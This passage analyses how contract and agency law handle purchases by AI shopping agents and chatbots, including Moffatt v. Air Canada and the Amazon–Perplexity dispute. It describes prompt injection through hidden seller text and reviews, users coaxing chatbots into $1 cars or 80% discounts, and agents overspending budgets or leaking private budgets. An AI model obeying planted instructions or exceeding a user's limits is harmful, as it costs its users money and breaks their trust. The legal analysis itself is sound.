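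Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, reaches a similar result through philosophy. People often predict what a complex program will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance. Sartor argues that these attributed states matter legally when users let software make choices that nobody reviews. Courts can then apply rules designed for humans, even though the software has no rights or duties.

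Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, proposes that courts treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" when they decide whether a contract exists. The company that uses the algorithm can then be said to have authorized or ratified the contract. This explains why most such contracts bind. But if a contract binds because the company authorized it, a lack of authorization should count against its being binding. A company that has never heard of an order its algorithm placed has also not ratified that order in the ordinary sense.

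In 2001, Anthony Bellia instead asked which theories of contract support enforcing deals between electronic agents. Bellia found the strongest support in theories that protect people's ability to pursue reasonable objectives through reliable arrangements. That reasoning clearly helps the seller, which cannot inspect every customer's instructions. It also gives the company an argument, because buying through software is not very reliable if the buyer's own spending limit has no legal effect.

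The two theories treat the chair order as follows:

| | Tool theory | Agency theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the $2,000 limit is | A setting that failed | A limit on actual authority |
| Starting point | The contract binds the company | The contract does not bind the company |
| What could change the result | Mistake or another general defense | Apparent authority or ratification |
| Who normally has to prove it | The company | The seller |
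| Can the seller withdraw? | No | Yes in the United States, until the company ratifies |

Both theories often lead to the same outcome. The company will probably have to pay if its conduct made the agent look authorized and the seller suspected nothing, and it will probably not have to pay if the seller knew that the order was an error. The choice of theory matters most when the seller is honest and the company did nothing to suggest that its agent could spend $20,000. This could happen with a first order from a new customer who will pay by invoice.

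### American statutes on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model law that every US state except New York has enacted. It applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without human review. Despite the word "agent", the official comments follow the tool theory. The law firm Proskauer quotes a comment that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

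Section 14, as it appears in the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* (1999), allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. A company therefore cannot escape the contract merely because nobody there saw the order. But the section provides only that a contract *may* be formed this way, and other law determines its terms.

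Section 9 of UETA makes an electronic record attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This test is close to circular for a disputed AI purchase, because the parties disagree about whether the purchase was that person's act. In the official comment's example, a person programs a computer to send purchase orders when inventory data meets certain conditions, and the orders count as that person's acts. The computer works as its owner intended, so the example does not settle what happens when software exceeds a limit its owner set. Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

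Another comment states that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". In 1999 it was often safe to assume that a company controlled both. Today the developer does most of the programming and the user types a sentence. Proskauer points out that a developer might program a tool to favor a preferred shop, which the user did not intend. It also gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Neither the developer nor the user intended that purchase. If the purchase binds the user, it must be because the user took the risk of using the tool.

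In their comments, UETA's drafters anticipated that software could one day act autonomously, and they left room for courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The statute therefore gives the seller the better starting position without ruling out an argument that the software exceeded its authority. The drafters also caution in the introductory note that UETA is not a general contracting statute.

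The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 leaves more room for the agency theory. Under the act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, "so long as" their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not define when an action is attributable. The chair company could argue that an order for ten times the limit is not attributable to it, and the seller would answer that the company chose to run the software. Proskauer thinks the clause leaves the question to the terms of service or general contract law. The clause may matter most in New York, whose own statute does not mention electronic agents.

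### Attribution under the UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under Article 7, any procedure the parties agreed on for attributing an automated system's actions applies first. A trading platform's rules might, for example, treat any order sent with a member's access key as that member's order. Without such a procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

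The guide explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. It lists factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating settings and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usages and the parties' earlier practices.

In the chair case, most of these point to the company, which started the agent, set the budget and would receive the chairs. The provider built and hosts the software, but it was not trying to buy chairs. The provider's control over the model might matter more if it bought in its own name, or if it programmed the agent to order extra goods so that the provider would earn a commission.

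The words "for that purpose" could help someone in Fowler's position, who used Operator to compare prices and could argue that he never used it for the purpose of buying. However, the guide does not require users to know about each operation that follows from their instructions, and OpenAI, the other obvious party to whom the order could be attributed, did not intend to buy the eggs either. A court would probably attribute the order to Fowler and consider separately the fact that he did not expect it.

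Attribution does not make a contract valid. If a person signs a contract at gunpoint, the signature is attributable to that person, who can still cancel the contract. Similarly, article 7 attributes the chair order to the company, but whether the order became a binding contract depends on other rules, which paragraph 4 preserves. Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected actions.

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce decides who bears the risk of an unauthorized message, and it sometimes lets the recipient rely on the message as the apparent sender's even after learning that an unauthorized person sent it. UNCITRAL describes the new article 7 as more limited, since it only links an output to a person instead of to the system itself.

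The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, but it also says that article 7 does not displace agency law. Agency law applies here mainly to people who use software for someone else, such as the office manager. Article 7 may attribute the order to the manager, and agency law then decides whether the manager's act binds the company. The article does not require a court to treat the software itself as an agent. The drafters also considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from how a system was designed and put into operation, but left this to judges.

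### The case against treating software as an agent

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept agency law as a source of ideas for designing software but oppose applying it directly. An agency relationship begins when two people agree to it, and software cannot agree to anything. The law also deters human agents from misconduct by threatening them with lost pay and damages, but these threats do not deter a program. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has also found that such methods have no simple counterpart for AI agents.

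Desai and Riedl also worry that companies will use the software's supposed independence to avoid responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl see the same danger in Chopra and White's view that, once artificial agents hold enough executive power, denying them legal personality would achieve nothing.

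Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* compares Air Canada with Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that also argued that software was more than a tool, but for the opposite purpose. Quoine wanted a court to treat what the software "knew" as its human user's knowledge, while Air Canada wanted to separate itself from its software altogether.

These are good reasons not to make software a legal person, but weaker reasons to ignore the company's $2,000 limit. The dispute over the chairs is between the company and the seller, and both respond to the threat of losing money. A court can use the limit to divide the loss between them without asking whether the software agreed to anything or fears a penalty. Desai and Riedl themselves describe an AI agent as exceeding its authority when it pays more for a phonograph than its user's stated maximum.

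The stronger objection is that the seller could usually claim damages from a human agent but not from software. If the company is not bound by the chair order, the seller bears the loss unless the provider has to pay. The company could have avoided the loss by setting a $2,000 limit on the card, whereas the seller could not see the instruction. This favors holding the user to the contract for ordinary orders.

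Desai and Riedl expect technical controls to prevent many of these disputes. In their example, a historian asks an agent for works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit. The limit stops this purchase because the price is so high, but a company card with a $50,000 limit would accept an unauthorized $20,000 order for chairs.

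### The provider as the agent

A court could also treat the provider as the user's agent and the software as the provider's tool. A provider is normally a company, so it meets the Restatement's requirement that an agent be a person. The $2,000 limit would then be an ordinary limit on the provider's authority. If the user were not bound by the chair order, the seller could claim damages from the provider, which might be able to pay them.

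*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) concludes that this is the only plausible way to fit AI agents into agency law. The paper considers whether the software could instead be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. It rejects this because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests before those of the agent who appointed it. Software has no assets to pay with, and its developer's instructions can override the user's.

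The same overriding instructions make it harder to call the provider an agent, since an agent must act under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl cite OpenAI's February 2025 model specification, which ranks the platform's rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. But a human broker also follows the firm's rules and refuses illegal requests while still acting for the client. Higher-ranking instructions are a serious problem only if they stop the user from controlling the purchase itself, for instance by steering it to a shop that pays the provider.

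The provider must also have agreed to act for the user, which most terms of service will deny. Under § 1.02 of the Restatement, the parties' label does not decide the matter, so a court would look at what the provider did. A service that takes a shopping request, chooses a seller and places the order looks rather like a buying agent. A company that only publishes software that people run on their own computers does not. There is some precedent outside shopping. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

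The provider may also be working for the other party to the transaction. In one example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a traveler asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for less than $300. Even if the agent is helpful, the traveler is at most the airline's counterparty. If the agent books a $500 flight, the traveler's complaint is about whether they agreed to that price, not whether the agent had authority to act for them.

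### Agents with no identifiable principal

All these approaches assume that someone can find the user. But an anonymous person might fund an agent with cryptocurrency and abandon it, or a program might copy itself to new computers. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data center. They add that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

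If such an agent orders chairs, the tool theory still attributes the order to whoever started the agent, but the seller may never learn who that is. If there is no user, the order has no legal effect as a contract, because the software cannot be a party and nobody can ratify the order. The seller may still have received a payment and shipped the chairs to a warehouse, so somebody has to decide who owns the money and the chairs.

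Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent as a legal object that belongs to one or more identified legal persons. Organizations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Registration would let a seller identify the legal person behind an agent, but it would not by itself settle whether that person must pay for an unauthorized order.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The paper separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects each act to a human principal, which the A-corp does by having a human owner. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. The A-corp is meant to do this through incentives, because AIs that control its resources would have reason to share control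 only with AIs that have the same goals.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow something similar. A person could create a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires the company to act as software determines, and then leave the company without members. Critics reply that many state laws dissolve a company that remains without members, often after 90 days. A company that keeps a human member avoids this problem and is closer to an A-corp.

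Either kind of entity would be a legal person, so it could be the chair company's agent in the full sense, with authority it could exceed. If it ordered $20,000 of chairs on a $2,000 limit, the seller could sue it for the lost $5,000 profit. But owners of a company do not normally have to pay its debts. If the entity has only $500 in its account and no insurance, the seller will lose $4,500 despite knowing who owns it.

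## When an unauthorized transaction binds the user anyway

If a court treats the company's $2,000 limit as a limit on the agent's authority, the chair seller can still rely on apparent authority. The unauthorized order binds the company from the start if the seller reasonably believed, because of the company's own conduct, that the agent had authority to place it. The company then owes the full $20,000, even if it never ratifies the order.

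### What the seller has to show

The standard English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director managed a company's property and hired a firm of architects for a planned development. The development did not go ahead, and the architects sued the company for their fees. The company argued that the director had no authority to hire them. It had never appointed him managing director, but the board knew he was acting as one and let him continue, so the Court of Appeal made the company pay.

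Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no authority to make:

1. Someone represented to the other side that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract.
2. The representation came from people with actual authority to manage that part of the business.
3. The other side relied on it in making the contract.
4. The company's constitution allowed it to make such a contract and to delegate the power to make it.

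Legislation has since removed much of the force of the fourth condition, but the other three still matter for AI agents.

A representation can consist of conduct. A company that gives someone the title of finance director represents that this person has the authority finance directors usually have. Nobody yet knows how much an AI shopping agent is usually authorized to spend, so a seller can infer very little from a company's decision to use one. The seller needs more specific evidence, such as proof that the company opened a trade account, gave the agent the login and paid for three earlier orders of $15,000 each. The law is even less clear for consumers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists as unsettled whether a shopper gives an agent apparent authority by setting it up and using it.

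The agent cannot make the representation itself. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (House of Lords, 1986), a manager falsely told the other side that his employer had specially approved a ship charter. The other side knew that he had no general authority to make such a deal, and the employer was not bound. So if the chair company's agent writes to the seller that its user has approved $20,000, the seller has no more evidence of the company's approval than before. An intern who connects the agent to a supplier's ordering system cannot make the representation for the company either, unless the company has put the intern in charge of purchasing or made it look that way.

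Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the company cancels the agent's permission, a supplier that has been filling the agent's orders for months can still assume the agent has permission until someone tells it otherwise. A shop that has never dealt with the agent cannot make this argument.

English law requires the seller to have relied on the representation. The American definition in § 2.03 of the Restatement requires a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct and does not list reliance separately. The difference is usually small, since making the contract because of the representation is enough reliance. It could matter more for a shop whose software accepts every order automatically, because that shop would have taken the $20,000 order from anyone, and it is hard to say that it relied on the company's trade account. A shop that ships large orders on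 credit only to established accounts can show that it accepted the order because of the account.

### When the seller does not know that an agent is involved

Apparent authority depends on the seller knowing that it is dealing with someone's agent, and many online sellers do not know this. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, visits by AI browsers often look the same as visits by people using an ordinary browser. When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, Instacart would have assumed that Fowler had placed the order, so it had no reason to form any view about Operator's authority.

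A court would probably reach a similar result through the ordinary rules of contract formation. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) cites *Smith v Hughes* (1871), under which a court asks whether a reasonable person would think that a party meant to be bound. An order from Fowler's account, paid with Fowler's card, passes that test fairly easily. He privately intended only to compare prices, but that does not change how the order looked.

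Holder and McDonald think that English law attributes contracts made through AI agents to whoever deploys them, citing *Freeman and Lockyer*. They describe the software as an instrument of its principal that works much like an agent with actual or apparent authority. Combining the tool theory with the agency theory in this way is harmless when both lead to the same result. But under *Freeman and Lockyer*, a principal is not bound by every act of an agent. The architects who sued in that case would have lost if they had known that the director who hired them lacked authority.

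### Why a limit in the prompt rarely protects the user

The company's $2,000 limit is in a prompt that the seller cannot read. A private instruction limits what the agent is allowed to do, but it does not change what the company's conduct has led the seller to believe. If a private instruction could release the company from the sale, sellers would bear the risk of limits they had no way to discover, and a dishonest buyer could invent one afterwards.

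The legal scholar Oliver, as summarized by Gilbert + Tobin, reaches an even stricter result without using agency law. Oliver argues that someone who sets up an AI program to make contracts offers to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. The limit in the prompt would then be irrelevant even without a trade account or earlier orders. This approach avoids difficult questions about what the software intended, but an offer made through conduct extends only as far as a reasonable person would understand it to. A company that starts a shopping agent does not obviously offer to pay any price for any number of chairs.

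A limit does protect the company if the seller knows about it, whether from the agent or from anyone else. Gilbert + Tobin describes an experiment in which AI agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum in about 10% of cases. The rate rose toward 20% when the budget was in the middle of the price range. The agents also routinely disclosed their users' budgets after being told to keep them private. If an agent mentions a $2,000 budget during a negotiation and then orders $20,000 worth of chairs, the seller has a very good reason to question the order.

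The seller can also lose if the circumstances should have made it suspicious. In *A L Underwood v Bank of Liverpool* (1924), a director paid checks made out to his company into his own bank account. This was unusual enough that the bank should have asked whether he had authority to do it. An online seller might likewise need to check an order that is ten times the customer's usual size or goes to an address the customer has never used.

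How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how often such orders are wrong. Suppose a furniture seller receives 30 orders a year like the chair order, each far above what the customer normally buys, and ten of them are mistakes. In the chair example, a mistaken order that stands costs the two sides $10,000 together, while cancelling it before shipping costs them nothing. Asking every such customer to confirm would therefore save about

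⅓ × $10,000 ≈ $3,300

per order, at the price of an email and a short delay. If only one such order in a thousand were a mistake, asking would save about $10 and the seller could more reasonably ship without doing so. Judges do not usually do this kind of sum, but it helps explain why an order can look normal from one customer and suspicious from another.

### Promises by a business's own chatbot

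When a business uses an AI agent to deal with its customers, the business is now the principal, and the customer wants to hold it to commitments made through the agent. The representation is easier to prove here, because a business that puts a customer service chatbot on its own website clearly represents that the chatbot can answer questions about its products and policies. It is less clear that the business also represents that the chatbot can change a price.

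The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

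The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal seems to have made two small addition errors, since its itemized figures add up to C$670.88 in damages.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that does not require a contract on the terms the chatbot stated. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a late refund. But its view that customers need not check one part of a website against another would help a customer who had to show that they reasonably believed the chatbot had authority.

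*Moffatt* is weak authority beyond its facts. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Air Canada defended the case badly. The airline relied on its tariff without providing the relevant part, and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Its argument that it was not liable for a chatbot's statements would now face a further obstacle in California. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a state law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A business could still argue that the customer should not have believed the chatbot.

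That argument is very strong in the case of the $1 car. Gilbert + Tobin recount that Chris Bakke told a General Motors dealer's chatbot to treat its offers as irrevocable, then offered a dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and called this a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies". No reasonable person thinks that a dealer sells new SUVs for a dollar. The assurance that the deal was binding came from the chatbot, at the buyer's prompting, so it doesn't show what the dealer had approved.

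The choice between contract and tort would matter a lot to Bakke. A buyer with a valid contract can claim the car or its value. Damages for negligent misrepresentation would at most put the buyer back where he would have been without the false statement, so he might recover only the cost of a taxi to the dealership. In Moffatt's case the amount would have been about the same either way, because the tribunal awarded the difference between the full fare and the fare the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect.

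The invented discount code is a closer case, though the only evidence for it is an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes how a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. The chatbot produced a code when the discount reached 80%. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments field. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

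Businesses give out discount codes through customer service, so a customer who asked once and received 10% off would have a fair claim. This customer had to work on the chatbot for an hour to get 80% off, and then saw the business's checkout reject the code. After that, the customer could not reasonably assume that the chatbot had authority to grant the discount.

Hinojosa argues that courts should generally hold businesses to their chatbots' promises through apparent authority, because the business chooses the chatbot, sets its rules and can monitor it. Hinojosa also warns that standard disclaimers could let businesses avoid this responsibility. That is a good objection to disclaimers buried in the terms of use, but a notice beside the chat window that reads "this assistant cannot change prices" is different because it shows customers exactly which promises not to believe. Such a notice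 would not have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot was explaining an existing policy, not changing a price.

### Limits that the seller's software can read

Apparent authority favors the chair seller largely because the seller cannot see the company's instruction. That could change if the order came with a machine-readable mandate, a record, which the seller's software can check, of what the user has allowed the agent to buy.

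Luitel describes how such a system could work. The provider keeps the user's original request and translates it into precise limits, which the user sees and approves. The provider then digitally signs the record so that others can verify who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. Before completing the sale, the seller's system checks the order against the limits and blocks it if it exceeds them.

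According to Luitel, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records that can show the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. It does not specify who bears the loss from a disputed purchase, how long each company must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

If the chair seller's software receives a mandate capped at $2,000 and accepts an order for $20,000 anyway, the seller can hardly say that it reasonably believed in the agent's authority. Apparent authority depends on what a reasonable seller would have believed, so the buyer does not need to prove that any of the seller's employees read the mandate or knew the limit.

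A seller that never installed the software to read mandates is in a stronger position for now, because courts are unlikely to blame a small furniture shop for ignoring a new technical standard. But if most shops come to check mandates automatically, a shop that does not will look more like the bank in *Underwood*. Public standards may take time to cover these cases. Luitel reports that a February 2026 draft from NIST proposes to start with agents that work inside an organization and leave agents from outside for later.

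Mandates can also make a user's position worse. Suppose the company types "up to $2,000", the provider's software writes $20,000 into the mandate, and an employee approves it without noticing the extra zero. The seller has a signed statement that the company allowed a $20,000 order, which is better evidence than any trade account. The provider's record of the original request might support the company's claim against the provider, but it does not weaken the seller's claim, because the seller saw only the mandate.

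The result should be different if the employee never saw the mandate. The only statement about the agent's authority would then come from the agent or the provider's software. On the reasoning in *Armagas*, that does not count as a representation by the company. The seller would have to show that the company had let the provider issue mandates in its name. The company may well have done so when it accepted the terms of service. Much will depend on whether the system asks users to approve their limits or only records that they did.

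A mandate also resolves only the questions its terms address. If it permits "office chairs, up to $2,000", the parties can still dispute whether the limit includes delivery when an order comes to $1,950 plus $180 for delivery. The agent could also show the same mandate to ten shops and spend $2,000 at each. Because no shop would see the other orders, each could reasonably believe its own sale was within the limit, and the company could be bound to all ten. Preventing this requires a record that connects the purchases, or a payment firm that stops paying once the total reaches $2,000.

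### Instructions hidden on the seller's page

If the chair seller hides a line on its product page that makes the company's agent order too many chairs, the seller cannot rely on apparent authority, because it knows that its own text caused the excess.

The result is less obvious if the hidden text doesn't push the agent over its limit. Suppose the agent would have bought chairs for $1,500 elsewhere, but a hidden instruction makes it choose this seller's chairs for $1,900. The order is within the $2,000 limit, so the company may not be able to argue that the agent lacked authority. It would do better to argue that the seller obtained the contract by deception, which would normally make it voidable.

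Sellers also write text for AI agents that is neither hidden nor false, such as "recommended quantity for a small office: 10". A human buyer might follow that advice too, and sellers are allowed to recommend their own products. A court would have to decide when such text stops being advertising and becomes interference with the buyer's instructions. It could sensibly start by asking whether a person could have seen the text, because sellers have no need to hide ordinary advertising.

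If an outsider planted the instruction in a customer review on the page, an honest seller may still reasonably believe the agent has authority, particularly for an order of normal size. But the seller runs the page and, unlike the company, can screen its reviews for hidden text. If several customers' agents suddenly order ten times the usual amount from the same page, the seller should check before shipping.

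The seller may answer that the company chose an agent that outsiders can easily trick. Such weaknesses are sometimes public. For example, Search Engine Journal reports that in August 2025 Brave, a browser company, published details of a prompt injection flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The flaw let attackers reach data in other open tabs. But a careless choice of software is not in itself a representation to the seller. It could support a negligence claim against the company, though a seller that has read about the flaw also has more reason to question a strange order.

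### Sites that ban agents their customers have authorized

A user can fully authorize an agent that the seller does not want on its site, as in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it did not allow this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

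Amazon's main claim against Perplexity was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's store, finding that Comet probably entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

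The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. On these facts, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

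*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were interpreting the word "access" in one statute, although their description resembles the tool theory of contracts. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left tort claims open. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, reads the opinion as inviting a close look at what each provider does. A provider whose own computers log in to the shop might count as the one gaining access.

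MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon's new claims rely on contract law. That same week, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse and told users that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Lifting the March order therefore has not settled whether Amazon can keep Comet out, and the Ninth Circuit itself noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

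Neither court had to decide whether a purchase through Comet binds the customer. That is a separate question, because permission to enter a site and authority to buy come from different people:

| | Permission to enter the site | Authority to buy for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The site's operator | The user |
| Who is protected if it is missing | The operator | The user |
| Likely consequence if it is missing | The operator may block the agent, close the account or sue | The purchase may not bind the user |

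Suppose Comet buys a particular $40 kettle on Amazon because a customer told it to. Comet had actual authority from the customer, so the customer cannot escape the purchase on the ground that Amazon bans agents. The ban exists for Amazon's benefit. Amazon might be able to cancel the order if its terms allow it, but once it has shipped the kettle and taken the money, it will have trouble arguing that there was never a sale. Conversely, a shop that welcomes AI agents does not thereby give them authority to spend their users' money.

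The hardest case is a banned agent that also exceeds its authority. Suppose Comet buys ten kettles when the customer asked for one. If Amazon could not tell that software had placed the order, its belief that the customer wanted ten may be reasonable. If it had detected Comet and shipped anyway, its own public warnings would count against it. Amazon cited Comet's security weaknesses in the lawsuit as evidence of harm to customers, so it could hardly claim that it fully trusted an unusual order from the same software.

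A site could try to avoid the problem with a term that makes customers responsible for everything an agent does in their accounts. If the customer accepted that term personally, it is strong evidence for the seller, although consumer law may limit it. But an agent that opens a new account may also click "I agree" itself. Frankfurt Kurnit doubts that users in this position necessarily had notice of the terms. Using the agent's acceptance to prove its authority would also be circular, because an agent cannot create its own authority by agreeing that it has it.

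## Ultra vires: limits on the powers of companies and public bodies

An AI agent's contract has no legal effect if the organization using the agent had no power to make that kind of contract, even if it gave the agent every permission it could. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". The organization lacks capacity, meaning that nobody could do the act on its behalf. The problem with the $20,000 chair order was instead a lack of authority, because the company could have bought chairs at any price but had not allowed its agent to spend that much.

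The difference matters most for ratification. A company can ratify an unauthorized order because its approval supplies the missing permission. If the company never had the power to place the order, its approval has no more effect than the order did.

### The Ashbury case

In Victorian England, a company's founding document, the memorandum of association, was on a public register and listed the kinds of business the company existed to do. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company existed "to make and sell, or lend on hire" railway carriages and the like. It agreed to finance a railway that a contractor named Riche and his brother were to build from Antwerp to Tournai in Belgium, but it later backed out. When Riche sued, the company argued that it had never had the power to make the agreement.

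The judges in the court below the House of Lords split evenly. Justice Blackburn thought that any corporation can make contracts of every kind unless the legislature takes that power away, and he found no sign that the Companies Act of 1862 had done so. In 1875 the House of Lords disagreed and held that the Act gave a company power to pursue only the objects in its memorandum, so the contract was void. Lord Cairns added that the company could not have ratified it even if every member had agreed.

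The shareholders could not waive the limit because it came from Parliament and also protected people who had no vote, such as lenders and future shareholders. Even if every shareholder had signed an instruction for the company's AI agent to finance the Belgian railway, the contract would still have been void.

### Why legislatures largely ended the rule for companies

Riche could have read the memorandum, and English courts treated people who dealt with a company as if they had read it. But few suppliers read such a document before filling an order, and one who did might still have to guess whether a load of coal was for a permitted business. Companies also avoided the rule by writing objects clauses that covered almost any trade. The rule then did little to protect shareholders, but it could still defeat the claim of a supplier to a company with a narrow, old-fashioned clause. American courts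 softened the rule by usually refusing to hear an ultra vires objection once one side had fully performed the contract.

Britain changed the law in steps. Under an amended section of the Companies Act 1985 (*Part I Formation and Registration of Companies; Juridical Status and Membership*, 2005), shareholders could ratify an act beyond the company's capacity by special resolution, which takes a three-quarters majority. Under *Ashbury*, even a unanimous vote could not ratify such an act. Shareholders needed a separate special resolution to release the directors from liability.

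Section 39 of the *Companies Act 2006* went further by preventing anyone from challenging the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution left it without capacity. According to the Act's official notes, a company may have unrestricted objects, and any restriction it does adopt limits the directors' powers. In effect, Parliament turned most problems of a company's capacity into problems of authority within the company.

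Section 40 protects outsiders from those internal limits. If someone deals with a company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind it, or to authorize others to do so, as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider has no duty to ask about limits, and the law presumes good faith. Knowing that an act is beyond the directors' powers is not by itself bad faith. The section is more generous to outsiders than apparent authority, which an outsider cannot rely on if it knows the agent lacks authority.

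But section 40 covers limits that come from the constitution or the shareholders, not limits that come only from an agent's prompt. Suppose the chair company is English and its shareholders have resolved that purchases above $10,000 need their consent. The board ignores them and lets the agent spend $25,000. The seller can enforce the $20,000 order even if it knew about the resolution, unless something else shows bad faith. If the board itself set the $2,000 limit, section 40 does not remove it, and the seller has to rely on apparent authority.

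Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, has a similar rule in section 124 of its corporation law. Under FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, no act of a corporation is invalid because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. Both systems keep some remedies, mostly for people inside the company:

| | United Kingdom | Delaware |
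|---|---|---|
| Stopping the act | A shareholder can sue, unless the company is already legally obliged to do it | A stockholder can sue, and the court may cancel a contract if that is fair and all its parties are before the court |
| Recovering the loss | The directors, or others responsible, remain liable | The corporation can sue current or former officers and directors |
| Deals with insiders | The company can cancel a deal with a director or a connected person | No special rule in section 124 |
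| Action by the state | None in these sections | The Attorney General can sue to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation |

When a Delaware court cancels such a contract, it can award the other side compensation for its losses but not for expected profits. If the chair order had been beyond the corporation's own powers and a stockholder had persuaded the court to cancel it after the chairs shipped, the seller could recover the $3,000 cost of the return but not its $5,000 profit.

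Timing limits these remedies. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a shareholder objected to a merger that allegedly broke the company's charter. As Widener Law recounts, the court held that section 124 barred the shareholder from invalidating the merger because the shareholder had not sued to stop it. The court did allow the claim against the directors for breach of duty to go ahead. An AI agent can place an order in seconds, before any shareholder hears of it, so a shareholder could realistically stop a company from using an agent for a forbidden line of business, but could not realistically stop a particular purchase.

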